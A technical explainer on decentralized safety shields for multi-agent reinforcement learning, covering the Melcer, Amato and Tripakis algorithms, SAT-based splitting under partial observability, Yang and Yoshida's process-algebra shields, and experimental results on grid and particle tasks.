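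No choice of sets can keep all six. Any two of (left, left), (stay, stay) and (right, right) create an unsafe combination:

- If the sets allow (left, left) and (stay, stay), blue can stay while orange moves left into it.
- If they allow (stay, stay) and (right, right), blue can move right into orange while orange stays.
- If they allow (left, left) and (right, right), the agents can swap places.

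A decentralized shield can therefore keep only one of these three joint actions. With the other three safe ones, that makes four at most.

The algorithm doesn't always reach four. If it starts from (left, left), it cannot add "stay" or "right" for blue, because orange may move left. It can add both remaining actions for orange. Only three joint actions remain, and blue must move left whenever orange is next to it, even if orange only wants to stand still. The table shows the result for every possible start:

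| Starting joint action | Blue first | Orange first |
|---|---|---|
| (left, left) | 3, blue gives way | 3, blue gives way |
| (left, stay) | 4 | 3, blue gives way |
| (left, right) | 3, orange gives way | 3, blue gives way |
| (stay, stay) | 4 | 4 |
| (stay, right) | 3, orange gives way | 4 |
| (right, right) | 3, orange gives way | 3, orange gives way |

If the designer's abstraction allows for failed moves, the four joint actions that remain at d = −1 already form a Cartesian set, so the algorithm keeps all four wherever it starts.

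### Which agent gets the right of way

With one empty cell between the agents (d = −2), only (right, left) is unsafe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm lets whichever agent it takes first keep all three moves. The other agent loses the move into the empty cell. If blue comes first, the finished shields are:

| Distance d | Blue may choose | Orange may choose | Safe joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
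| −1 | left, stay | stay, right | 4 of 6 |
| −2 | left, stay, right | stay, right | 6 of 8 |
| −3 or less | left, stay, right | left, stay, right | 9 of 9 |

Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. The lower-priority agent must accommodate anything the other may do, but the other must always leave it a safe action. In this example, the priority also affects how closely the agents can follow each other. Blue can follow orange with one empty cell between them when both travel right, but orange needs two empty cells to follow blue when both travel left.

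The order in which the algorithm considers the agents can determine whether the best joint action remains allowed. In the example by Adalat and colleagues, only (1, 1) is unsafe and (1, 0) earns the most. Starting from (0, 0), the 2022 algorithm keeps (1, 0) if it considers agent 1 first and loses it if it considers agent 2 first. A designer who knows which agent's freedom matters more should therefore choose the order accordingly.

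The published pseudocode suggests shuffling the agents each time, so that different agents can have priority in different situations. But in any one situation, the same agent always gives way, because the algorithm makes the choice before the agents start. If this is a problem, the designer can compute two sets of shields and have the agents use one on odd steps and the other on even steps. This requires synchronized step counters but no messages, and it is safe if the centralized shield's next state depends only on the next label.

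### What the theorem guarantees

Melcer and colleagues prove that if the input is a valid centralized shield, the individual shields together enforce everything it enforces and never leave an agent without an allowed action. The proof establishes by induction that two things hold at every step:

- All the individual automata are in the shield state that the centralized shield would be in. The check on R ensures this, because the next label can point to only one state.
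- Every combination of allowed actions is in C(g, l). This is true of the starting joint action, and step 4 preserves it with each addition.

The centralized shield would therefore also have allowed every run of the team. The agents always have an action because the starting joint action stays in their sets. Turning the sets and tables into automata doesn't change which runs are possible.

The theorem assumes that every joint action is available in every state. Melcer and colleagues give a counterexample for when this assumption fails. Two states have the same label, and the environment moves between them at random. Only the joint action (0, 1) is possible in one state, and only (1, 0) in the other. The centralized shield allows both joint actions, and the environment rules out whichever is impossible. Individual shields cannot allow both without also allowing (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the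 centralized shield forbids. If they allow only one, the team cannot act in the state that requires the other. A designer can often avoid this problem by modelling an impossible move as one that has no effect, such as a robot driving against a wall and staying where it is.

Each agent must also be able to compute the label on its own at every step. It doesn't have to see anything else, so agents may have different information about goals or rewards. As Tripakis and Amato point out, the team is safe only as long as every agent follows its shield. If blue ignores its shield at d = −1 and moves right, orange's shield cannot prevent the collision, since it allows orange to stay.

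### How much freedom survives

A decentralized shield is maximally permissive if no other decentralized shield allows everything it allows and more. Melcer and colleagues state that when the centralized shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, their algorithm produces a maximally permissive shield that allows everything the centralized shield allows. This claim is slightly too strong because the algorithm uses a stricter test for ambiguity.

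Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, all four joint actions are safe, and the next label is "same" or "different". The shield has to record whether both chose 0 or both chose 1. Each agent can work this out from the label and its own choice, so the shield is unambiguous by the definition. But the automata don't use the agent's own choice. The algorithm would need to list two states under "same" but cannot, so it keeps only two of the four joint actions. The claim holds if the next label alone determines the next shield state.

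Under that condition, and if the centralized shield allows every safe joint action, the result is maximally permissive even when the centralized shield isn't Cartesian. This follows from the argument that one pass is enough, because adding another action to any agent's set would create an unsafe combination. But the sets may not be the largest possible, as in the example that starts from (left, left).

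The search order can also cause the algorithm to miss a larger set. Suppose two agents stand diagonally next to each other on an open grid, with five moves each. There are two cells that both agents could enter, so 23 of the 25 joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm allows the first agent all five moves and the second only three, which leaves 15 joint actions. Removing one move from each agent instead would leave 16. The algorithm finds this solution only from certain other starts, such as a joint action in which the agents move into different cells of the two.

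However, allowing more joint actions doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Adalat and colleagues note that a large set may contain many poor actions and still exclude the coordinated behaviour that earns the highest reward. They add that a stricter shield can make coordination easier to learn.

### Running time

With n agents and five moves each, the algorithm checks at most 5ⁿ − 1 new joint actions for each pair of shield state and label. That is 24 for two agents and 624 for four. Melcer and colleagues describe the total time as linear in the size of the centralized shield. Their formal bound is

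O(|G| × |L|² × |A| × Σ|Aᵢ|),

where G is the set of shield states, L the set of labels, A the set of joint actions and Aᵢ the set of agent i's actions. The number of labels appears squared because the test for ambiguity may have to go through every label that could come next. In practice only a few labels can follow any given state, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

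Splitting the centralized shield therefore takes little time compared with computing it. On a laptop, producing the decentralized shields took 273 seconds for the grid maps and 326 seconds for the particles with momentum, and most of this time went to computing the centralized shield. Splitting the grid shield took less than 30 seconds. The algorithm is harder to apply to larger teams because the centralized shield it needs as input grows exponentially with the number of agents.

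### Experiments on grid maps

Melcer and colleagues first tested the method on the four maps ISR, MIT, Pentagon and SUNY. Two agents had to swap positions, or reach the same targets from random starting cells. The rewards were the same as in the earlier experiments on these maps, except that the agents received the 100 points only when both had reached their targets. On average, the shields allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions before the split and 22.07 after it, a loss of about 5 percent.

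The loss is larger when the agents are close to each other. For two agents side by side on an open grid where moves always succeed, 22 joint actions are safe, but a Cartesian set of safe joint actions can contain at most 16. According to the paper, the individual shields are stricter when the agents are close and let at most one of them enter a contested area.

The agents trained with independent Q-learning for 2.5 million steps, using ten random seeds per setting. The researchers ran 100 test episodes for each trained team. They also tested teams with a different shield from the one used in training. The table gives average returns with standard errors. The last column also gives the average number of violations per 100 episodes. No team that ran with a shield had any violations.

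| Starts, map | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | Trained with centralized, tested with decentralized | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 89.5 ± 0.4 | 90.0 ± 0.6 (12.3) |
| Fixed, MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 72.8 ± 0.5 (0) |
| Fixed, Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 89.7 ± 0.3 (4.8) |
| Fixed, SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 83.3 ± 1.3 | 86.2 ± 0.4 (0) |
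| Random, ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 78.1 ± 1.8 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
| Random, MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 82.2 ± 0.3 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Random, Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 87.8 ± 0.7 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| Random, SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. The decentralized shields had the lower mean in six of the eight settings, but in four of those six the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Their losses on Pentagon and SUNY with random starts are more than twice the standard error of the difference, but so are their gains on SUNY with fixed starts and MIT with random starts. With only ten seeds, these results are weak evidence that decentralized shields do slightly worse.

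In the column with mixed shields, teams that trained with the centralized shield and then switched to the decentralized one lost at most 1.2 points. This suggests that the decentralized shields leave nearly all the good routes open, and that the gaps of seven and eight points on Pentagon arose during training. The large standard errors there suggest that training went badly in a few runs. If agents can exchange messages in a simulator but not in the field, training them with the centralized shield and deploying them with the decentralized one is worth trying.

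Removing the shield after training is dangerous, because teams trained with one then had more violations than teams that had never had a shield. On ISR with fixed starts, teams trained with the centralized shield had 50.6 violations per 100 episodes without it, teams trained with decentralized shields had 25.8, and teams that had never had a shield had 12.3. On Pentagon, the figures were 66.9, 5.4 and 4.8, in the same order.

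### Experiments with momentum

In the particle task, one agent starts nine units above and nine units to the left of the other and has to reach the opposite relative position, or the agents start from random relative positions. Splitting the shield reduced the average number of allowed joint actions from 21.67 to 20.81. The agents learned with deep Q-networks and had no memory. In one version they observed their relative position and velocity, and in the other only their position. In both versions the shields inferred the velocity from successive labels. Melcer and colleagues used ten seeds for the version with full observations and 50 for the other:

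| Agents observe | Starts | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position and velocity | fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 (3.0) |
| position and velocity | random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 (2.8) |
| position only | fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 (34.3) |
| position only | random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 (115.7) |

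The shields again prevented every violation. When the agents had full observations, splitting the shield made no difference to the return. When they observed only positions, the return was higher with the decentralized shields than with the centralized one, by about 12 points with fixed starts and 10 with random starts. The gap with random starts is more than four times its standard error. This is surprising because the centralized shield allows everything the decentralized shields allow and more.

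Melcer and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible reason why decentralized shields do so well. When each agent learns separately, a centralized shield can make the environment look non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same observed situation has different consequences at different times. In the corridor at d = −1, the centralized shield lets orange move left if blue also moves left, but otherwise it may replace orange's move and penalize orange. Orange cannot tell in advance which will happen. A decentralized shield that never allows "left" there is easier to learn from, and this may outweigh the lost freedom.

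This explanation only partly fits the particle task. Both kinds of shield take velocity into account, so the allowed actions can change for reasons that an agent without memory doesn't observe. Only the centralized shield also makes them depend on the other agent's choice.

The tests with mixed shields also suggest that the choice of shield affects more than learning. With random starts, teams trained with decentralized shields scored 80.5 when they kept them but 71.8 when they switched to the centralized one. With fixed starts, teams trained with the centralized shield fell from 70.9 to 62.2 when they switched to decentralized ones. The agents may have come to depend on the particular actions their shield substituted, since the shield had information about velocity that they lacked. Following the advice to train with one shield and deploy with the other therefore carries a risk for agents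 that see less than their shield.

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, provides independent evidence that changing restrictions can disrupt learning. For cases where no model exists, they trained a neural network to act as the shield while the agents were learning. The network gives each agent its own list of allowed actions, and training became unstable as these lists changed. An agent could come to prefer one action over the next by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰, and if the network then forbade that action, the following update was catastrophically large. The researchers had to limit how strongly an agent could prefer one action over another. But they used a policy-gradient method and think that Q-learning, which the particle experiments used, probably doesn't need this correction. Their shield also changed over time, whereas a centralized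 shield computed in advance follows fixed rules.

### The experiments repeated in 2024

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) repeated the version of the particle task with positions only and random starts, using ten seeds and a set-up close to the original. The 2022 decentralized method scored 83.1 and the centralized shield 81.3. The advantage of decentralized shields shrank from almost 10 points to less than 2, mostly because the centralized shield's score rose from 70.8.

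For their full paper that year, Melcer and colleagues ran the experiments again with 50 seeds and changed two things about the evaluation. In 2022, agents had still taken a random action 5 percent of the time during tests. Now they took none, because random moves had put agents without shields at a disadvantage. The researchers also reported discounted returns, in which a reward counts 10 percent less for every step the agents take to earn it. If agents lose 1 point in each of T steps and then earn 100, the two measures are:

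| Steps before the goal | Undiscounted return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 3.4 |

The discounted figures are therefore much lower and are not directly comparable with those from 2022. A few very long episodes also affect the undiscounted average far more than the discounted one, because a team that wanders for 500 steps without reaching its goal loses 500 points without discounting but only 10 with it.

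In the particle task, the new results were:

| Agents observe | Starts | 2022 method | Centralized shield | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position and velocity | fixed | 33.6 ± 0.0 | 33.6 ± 0.0 | 33.6 ± 0.0 (0) |
| position and velocity | random | 51.3 ± 2.1 | 51.7 ± 2.0 | 48.7 ± 2.0 (0.1) |
| position only | fixed | 33.6 ± 0.0 | 33.1 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.0 (0) |
| position only | random | 26.0 ± 3.2 | 29.7 ± 3.8 | 17.0 ± 3.5 (69.2) |

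With positions only and random starts, the centralized shield now had the higher mean, although the difference is within the margin of error. The new measure may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation if the earlier repetition, whose scores are on the same scale as those from 2022, had already removed most of the gap. The 2022 advantage probably came from that particular set of training runs or some detail of the set-up. This paper introduced non-stationarity as an explanation for why the two kinds of shield perform about equally well, but none of the experiments tests it directly.

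On the grid maps, the 2022 method had a lower mean than the centralized shield in four settings, a higher one in three and the same in one. It again fell furthest behind on Pentagon with random starts, where it averaged 32.4 against 39.6, a difference of about twice its standard error. It did better on SUNY with fixed starts, averaging 24.4 against 22.6. Both differences have the same sign as in 2022, so the effect of splitting a shield may depend on the map.

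After training, agents without shields rarely collided on the grid maps, with at most 4.0 violations per 100 episodes. During training, however, Melcer and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of violations by these agents and none by agents with shields. Random exploration probably caused many of the violations.

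## Splitting a joint shield among agents that see different things

The 2022 algorithm works only if every agent can compute the same label. Robots with short-range sensors often can't, because each one sees only its own surroundings. Melcer and colleagues published a method for such teams in 2024. It also starts from a centralized shield that the designer computes from the full model, but each agent's individual shield uses only that agent's observations.

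### One set of actions for all the states an agent confuses

Let C(q) be the set of joint actions that the centralized shield allows in state q of the abstraction, and let obsᵢ(q) be the observations that agent i may receive there. For each agent i and observation o, the method needs a set Dᵢ(o) of allowed actions. In every reachable state q, and for every combination of observations possible there, the following must hold:

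D₁(o₁) × … × Dₙ(oₙ) is a non-empty subset of C(q).

"Every combination" means the model treats the agents' observations as independent. If fog can blind both agents at once, the state must include whether there is fog.

An agent that observes o doesn't know which of the matching states it is in, so it has to use the same set Dᵢ(o) in all of them. The simplest way to find these sets, which Melcer and colleagues call the naive algorithm, is:

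1. For every state q, choose a Cartesian set of joint actions inside C(q). Call agent i's part of it Aᵢ(q).
2. For every agent i and observation o, let Dᵢ(o) be the intersection of the sets Aᵢ(q) over all states q in which agent i may observe o.
3. If any Dᵢ(o) is empty, report failure.

Step 2 only removes actions from sets that were already safe, so any shield the algorithm produces is safe. The danger is that nothing remains. In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They must choose the same action in state s₀ and opposite actions in state s₁. Agent 1 can tell the two states apart, but agent 2 can't. Each Cartesian set contains just one joint action, which leaves four ways to choose:

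| Choice in s₀ | Choice in s₁ | Agent 2's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 in s₀, 1 in s₁ | failure |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 in both | success |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 in both | success |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 in s₀, 0 in s₁ | failure |

Only the choices in which agent 1 adapts succeed. The naive algorithm picks a set for each state without considering the other states, so it may miss these choices.

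The same problem arises with rights of way. Suppose blue is in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid, sees only the neighbouring cells and has to move. If orange is in the top right or bottom left corner, both agents could enter the cell between them. If the designer gives orange the right of way in both cases, blue must go down in the first and right in the second. Blue can't see orange in either case, so it has no move that is safe in both. Giving blue the right of way in just one of the two cases solves this.

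### Leaving the choices to a solver

The time needed to try every combination of choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues list the candidates for each state and use a SAT solver to choose among them. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

The list M(q) for state q only needs Cartesian sets to which no agent could safely add an action, because replacing a set by a larger one can't make an intersection empty. To find them all, the algorithm starts with the set of all joint actions and goes through the unsafe ones. Whenever a candidate contains an unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces it with one copy per agent, each without that agent's part of the unsafe action. It then deletes any candidate that lies inside another. For the corridor with blue directly to the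 left of orange, this gives three candidates:

| Blue may choose | Orange may choose | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| left | left, stay, right | 3 |
| left, stay | stay, right | 4 |
| left, stay, right | right | 3 |

The 2022 algorithm would find only one of them, depending on where it started.

The formula has two kinds of variables. x(q, d) is true if the solver chooses candidate d for state q, and y(i, o, a) is true if agent i may take action a after observation o. Three constraints connect them:

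- Every state gets a Cartesian set. For each q: ⋁ x(q, d), over all d in M(q).
- No agent may take an action that the chosen set forbids, under any observation it could receive in that state. For each q, each d in M(q), each agent i, each action a outside dᵢ and each o in obsᵢ(q): x(q, d) ⇒ ¬y(i, o, a).
- Every observation leaves at least one action. For each i and o: ⋁ y(i, o, a), over all actions a.

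The first constraint uses "exclusive or" in the full paper but ordinary "or" in Melcer and colleagues' shorter report. The ordinary "or" is enough, because if the solver chooses two sets for a state, the second constraint forbids everything that either set forbids. The shield is then stricter but still safe.

In the two-state example, choosing (0, 0) for s₀ rules out action 1 for agent 2, and choosing (0, 1) for s₁ rules out action 0. The third constraint then fails, so the solver has to change one of the choices.

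If the solver finds no solution, no choice of sets works for this centralized shield and these observations. A safe team may still be possible if the agents have more memory, but no general method can determine how much they need. The difficulty might instead lie in states that the team could avoid, since the constraints cover every state the agents could reach under the centralized shield. In that case, the designer can mark the troublesome states as forbidden, recompute the centralized shield and try again.

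The constraints also do not favor permissive shields. The solver stops at the first solution it finds, even if another would leave the agents far more freedom. Melcer and colleagues leave measuring which safe shields are best for learning to future work.

### What a step of history changes

So far, each shield has used only the current observation. With one step of history, it also uses the previous one. The algorithm stays the same, except that obsᵢ(q) now contains every pair of successive observations that could end in state q.

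In the particle task where agents observe only positions, both the naive and the SAT-based algorithm fail when agents use a single position, because it doesn't reveal the velocity and the agents confuse states that require different actions. With two successive positions, the agents can determine the velocity, and both algorithms succeed in under three seconds.

History is expensive when there are many possible observations. These are the sizes and times for Flashlight, a task in which agents mostly can't see each other:

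| Grid | Steps of history | Variables | Time to split the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 s |
| 6 by 6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3.0 s |
| 6 by 6 | 2 | 25.8 million | 273 s |
| 10 by 10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 s |
| 10 by 10 | 1 | 5.8 million | 52.9 s |

Each added step multiplied the number of variables by about 40. SAT solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but Melcer and colleagues think these formulas are fairly easy to solve because many of their clauses contain only one or two variables.

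### Nearby-Obs: blind only where it is harmless

In Nearby-Obs, two agents move on the four grid maps from the earlier experiments, but they see each other only when they are at most two moves apart. The 2022 method doesn't apply, because the agents may observe different things. Both newer algorithms succeed without history, because agents close enough to collide in the next step see each other. When the agents are three or more moves apart, they can't collide in the next step, so every action is safe in all the states they can't tell apart.

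A sensor range of two moves is therefore enough for a decentralized shield if the agents can stop immediately, but agents with momentum need a longer range.

The agents learned with a recurrent neural network, which gives them some memory, and the researchers used 50 random seeds. Each entry is the average discounted return with its standard error, and the column for teams without a shield also gives violations per 100 test episodes:

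| Starts, map | Centralized shield | No shield (violations) | SAT-based | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ISR | 83.9 ± 0.0 | 81.2 ± 2.7 (0) | 78.6 ± 2.6 | 80.9 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed, MIT | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −47.0 ± 2.0 (0) | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −49.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fixed, Pentagon | 35.2 ± 8.6 | −46.5 ± 11.8 (1,482) | 48.5 ± 7.4 | −2.4 ± 8.5 |
| Fixed, SUNY | 2.5 ± 8.6 | 14.7 ± 8.7 (0) | −0.6 ± 8.5 | 2.4 ± 8.6 |
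| Random, ISR | 61.8 ± 5.4 | 5.6 ± 8.8 (113.4) | 45.0 ± 7.3 | 61.1 ± 5.7 |
| Random, MIT | −44.2 ± 3.4 | −43.5 ± 6.6 (159.8) | −42.2 ± 3.9 | −42.4 ± 3.7 |
| Random, Pentagon | −6.0 ± 9.2 | −42.0 ± 4.3 (56.9) | −25.1 ± 9.3 | −31.3 ± 6.1 |
| Random, SUNY | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −49.0 ± 0.0 (146.4) | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −49.0 ± 0.0 |

Rewards are discounted by 2 percent per step, so a team that wanders for all 500 steps of an episode without hitting anything scores −49.0. Almost no team learned the task on MIT, or on SUNY with random starts, so those rows don't show how much a shield reduces performance. On ISR with random starts and on Pentagon with fixed starts, the agents learned much better with a shield than without one.

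Melcer and colleagues expect shields from the naive and SAT-based algorithms to differ only by chance. Most of their results fit this, but on Pentagon with fixed starts the gap is 51 points, more than four times its standard error. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

### Flashlight: blind where it matters

Flashlight removes the conditions that make Nearby-Obs easy. The agents see only adjacent cells, and the safety rule requires them to move at every step. Each has a flashlight that extends the view to five units for one step and then must recharge. The abstraction doesn't track the charge. It assumes that any attempt to switch on the light may fail, so the shield has to keep the agents safe whether or not the light comes on.

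Two agents on opposite sides of an empty cell collide if both enter it, but in the dark they can't see each other. A shield without history must therefore decide in advance which agent may enter. If blue may enter a cell from the west in the dark, orange may never enter it from the east in the dark, even when blue is far away. Some combinations of these rules leave an agent without a move in some cell. The naive algorithm fails here, but the SAT-based one succeeds.

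With one step of history, the agents can use what they saw on the previous step. Tripakis and Amato give a three-step example. At step 0 the light is on and blue sees where orange is. At step 1 the light is off, but orange has made only one move, so blue can work out the few cells where orange might be and move freely if they are far enough away. At step 2 blue is again very uncertain about where orange is and has to follow the stricter rules.

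These are the results with random starts and ten seeds:

| Grid, recharge time | Centralized shield | No shield (violations) | 2 steps of history | 1 step | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, 3 | 84.7 ± 0.3 | 83.4 ± 0.2 (7.2) | 74.4 ± 0.4 | 74.9 ± 0.3 | 65.4 ± 1.1 |
| 6 by 6, 4 | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 82.7 ± 0.7 (5.1) | 72.0 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 53.1 ± 1.2 |
| 6 by 6, 5 | 81.6 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 0.3 (5.2) | 67.1 ± 0.7 | 56.0 ± 3.7 | −20.6 ± 14.0 |
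| 6 by 6, 6 | 76.9 ± 7.0 | 83.5 ± 0.3 (5.5) | 62.9 ± 1.7 | 30.0 ± 12.7 | −23.8 ± 15.8 |
| 10 by 10, 2 | 16.9 ± 14.3 | 43.2 ± 11.4 (6.9) | not tested | 57.2 ± 2.4 | −52.4 ± 0.3 |
| 10 by 10, 3 | 14.5 ± 17.3 | 18.3 ± 20.3 (9.3) | not tested | 38.1 ± 3.6 | −109.6 ± 7.4 |
| 10 by 10, 4 | 38.9 ± 8.0 | 49.8 ± 11.2 (6.4) | not tested | −55.1 ± 0.3 | −171.7 ± 12.8 |

On the 6 by 6 grid with a recharge time of 5, individual shields give a return of −20.6 without history and 56.0 with one step of history. Teams without a shield get 83.5 but have about five violations per 100 episodes, while the centralized shield gives 81.6 with no violations. Avoiding collisions therefore lowers the return by only about two points in this setting, and nearly all the rest of the individual shields' loss comes from their lack of information. Even with two steps of history, they stay 10 to 15 points below the centralized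 shield at every recharge time on this grid.

The largest loss is on the 10 by 10 grid with a recharge time of 4, where the agents score −171.7 without history and −55.1 with one step of history, compared with 49.8 without a shield. A team that breaks no rule can score below −49 only by hitting walls, which loses 10 points each time. A team that never arrives would have to hit walls in more than a quarter of its steps to score −171.7. Since the agents are not allowed to choose "stay", they probably push against walls instead.

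With recharge times of 2 and 3 on the same grid, one step of history led to higher average returns than the centralized shield or no shield. Only the 40-point lead over the centralized shield at a recharge time of 2 is clearly larger than the uncertainty. That lead fits the suggestion that agents learn better when the allowed actions depend only on what they can observe. But the paper's general claim that its shields perform about as well as the alternatives, or better, doesn't hold for Flashlight on the smaller grid.

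### Writing the intended behaviour as a process

The history in these shields records what an agent has observed, but not how the shields restrict the team's actions. When the published algorithm works out which observations could precede a state, it follows every transition in the model, including those the shields will forbid. So an agent can't rule out a position on the grounds that its teammate's shield would have blocked the move there.

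Yang and Yoshida use this information. The designer writes the intended safe behaviour in a small language, a process algebra, with these building blocks:

- Sh.P means that the next state must lie in the set Sh, and the process then continues as P.
- P₁ ∥g P₂ means "continue as P₁ if the current state is in the set g, and otherwise as P₂".
- μX.P repeats P whenever it comes to the name X.
- "idle" marks a successful end and "fail" an unsuccessful one.

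In their "blind agents" example, agent A1 has to go two cells down and agent A2 two cells right. Their paths cross, and each agent always receives the same observation. The process is

P = (Sh₁.Sh₂.Sh₃.idle) ∥g fail,

where g contains only the starting state and each Shₖ contains the one state the team should be in after step k. This corresponds to the following plan:

| Step | A1 | A2 | Afterwards |
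|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | stay | A1 is where the paths cross |
| 2 | down | right | A1 is at its target, A2 is where the paths cross |
| 3 | stay | right | both are at their targets |
| 4 | stay | stay | no change |

A program compiles the process into shields in three stages. It first turns the process into an automaton. It then builds a global machine, in which each state combines a position in the process with the set of environment states the team could be in. For each transition, it collects the joint actions that lead from all those environment states into the next set, and picks the largest Cartesian set among them. Finally, it gives each agent a local machine, which tracks every global machine state compatible with the agent's observations and allows only actions permitted in all of those states.

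In the example, the observations never change, so each local machine just counts steps. A1's machine allows the sequence down, down, stay, stay, and A2's allows stay, right, right, stay. Yang and Yoshida checked the result with PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model. Under every possible policy of the agents, the probabilities of a collision and of a shield allowing no action were both zero.

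The claim that no shield could handle this example using local observations alone is true only if the agents also have to reach their targets. If the rule only forbids two agents from being in the same cell, a shield that always outputs "stay" works without memory or observations.

The plan also works only if every move succeeds. If A1's first move fails, then in step 2 A1 and A2 both enter the cell where their paths cross. The local machines don't prevent this, because they ignore branches of the process that have ended in "fail" as long as another branch is still possible. In addition, the published construction selects joint actions that can lead to an intended state, even if they might also lead elsewhere. If moves can fail, the designer should model the failures and rely on the PRISM check to find any resulting collisions.

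### No collisions, but sometimes no action either

Yang and Yoshida tested two general-purpose processes on path-finding tasks. P₁ = μX.Ssafe.X requires only that the next state always be safe. After the first step, its global machine treats every safe state as possible. The only joint action that is safe from all of them is for every agent to stay in place, so the agents hardly move. P₂ has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so its global machine tracks far fewer possible states at a time.

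The agents chose at random among the actions their shields allowed. R is how far they could see, and they also had a rough indication of the direction to their targets. The last three columns give shares of runs:

| Grid, agents, obstacles | Shield, R | Collision | Shield failure | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, 2, 9 | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| | P₁, R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
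| | P₂, R = 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| | P₁, R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| | P₂, R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| | P₂, R = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 3 by 3, 3, 3 | none | 0.986 | 0 | 0.015 |
| | P₁, R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| | P₂, R = 1 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.292 |
| 4 by 4, 3, 9 | none | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| | P₁, R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| | P₂, R = 1 | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| | P₂, R = 2 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

Both processes prevented every collision, but collision counts miss shield failures, in which an agent's shield allows no action. Shield failures occurred in 32.5 percent of runs with P₂ and two blind agents on the 4 by 4 grid, and in 41.4 percent with three agents and R = 1 on the same grid.

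Seeing further helps prevent the failures, which Yang and Yoshida attribute to limited observation. But P₁ never failed with the same observations, so a shield that always offers an action exists in each of these settings. P₂ fails for the same reason as the naive algorithm. The program picks the largest Cartesian set for each branch separately, so an agent that can't tell the branches apart may be left with sets that have no action in common. A SAT solver could coordinate these choices, which Yang and Yoshida name as future work.

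They also used Q-learning to train teams of two agents on 3 by 3 grids with R = 1. No shield failed on these grids, and no shielded team collided. Agents with P₂ reached their targets most often, whether they had trained with it or received it only after training. Agents with P₁ did little better than random agents.

### What to do when a shield returns nothing

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for a single robot. The robot first brakes to a safe stop. If that isn't enough, it backs up to the last state in which it had an allowed action, then searches for new plans, and finally calls a human operator. The sequence depends on a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.

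In a team, an agent can cause a collision by stopping, as when blue misses a message in the corridor and stays in its cell while orange moves into it.

Path-finding programs that know every agent's move can repair this. In the simulator used in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), if forcing one agent to wait creates a new conflict, the next agent has to wait too. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) notes that agents never collide when they all wait, although repeated waiting can leave them stuck. But agents that can't exchange messages can't find out that a teammate's shield has failed, so they can't all stop in the same step.

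The shields therefore have to include the fallback from the beginning. If agents can stop at any time, the designer can require every agent's set to include "stay" for every observation. In the SAT encoding, this means setting y(i, o, stay) to true for all i and o. If "everybody stays" is safe in every state, a solution always exists and every agent always has an allowed action. In the corridor, this requirement doesn't make the shields more restrictive, because the largest Cartesian sets already let both agents stay.

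This doesn't work in Flashlight or for agents with momentum. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) note in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that complex environments don't always have a safe default action. They call a shield "proper" if it has a safe action for every state, and they check this before deployment. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, for a single agent that tracks the set of states it could be in. A shield that only has to avoid bad states may block every action, so they also require that the agent can still reach its goal, which keeps it out of dead ends.

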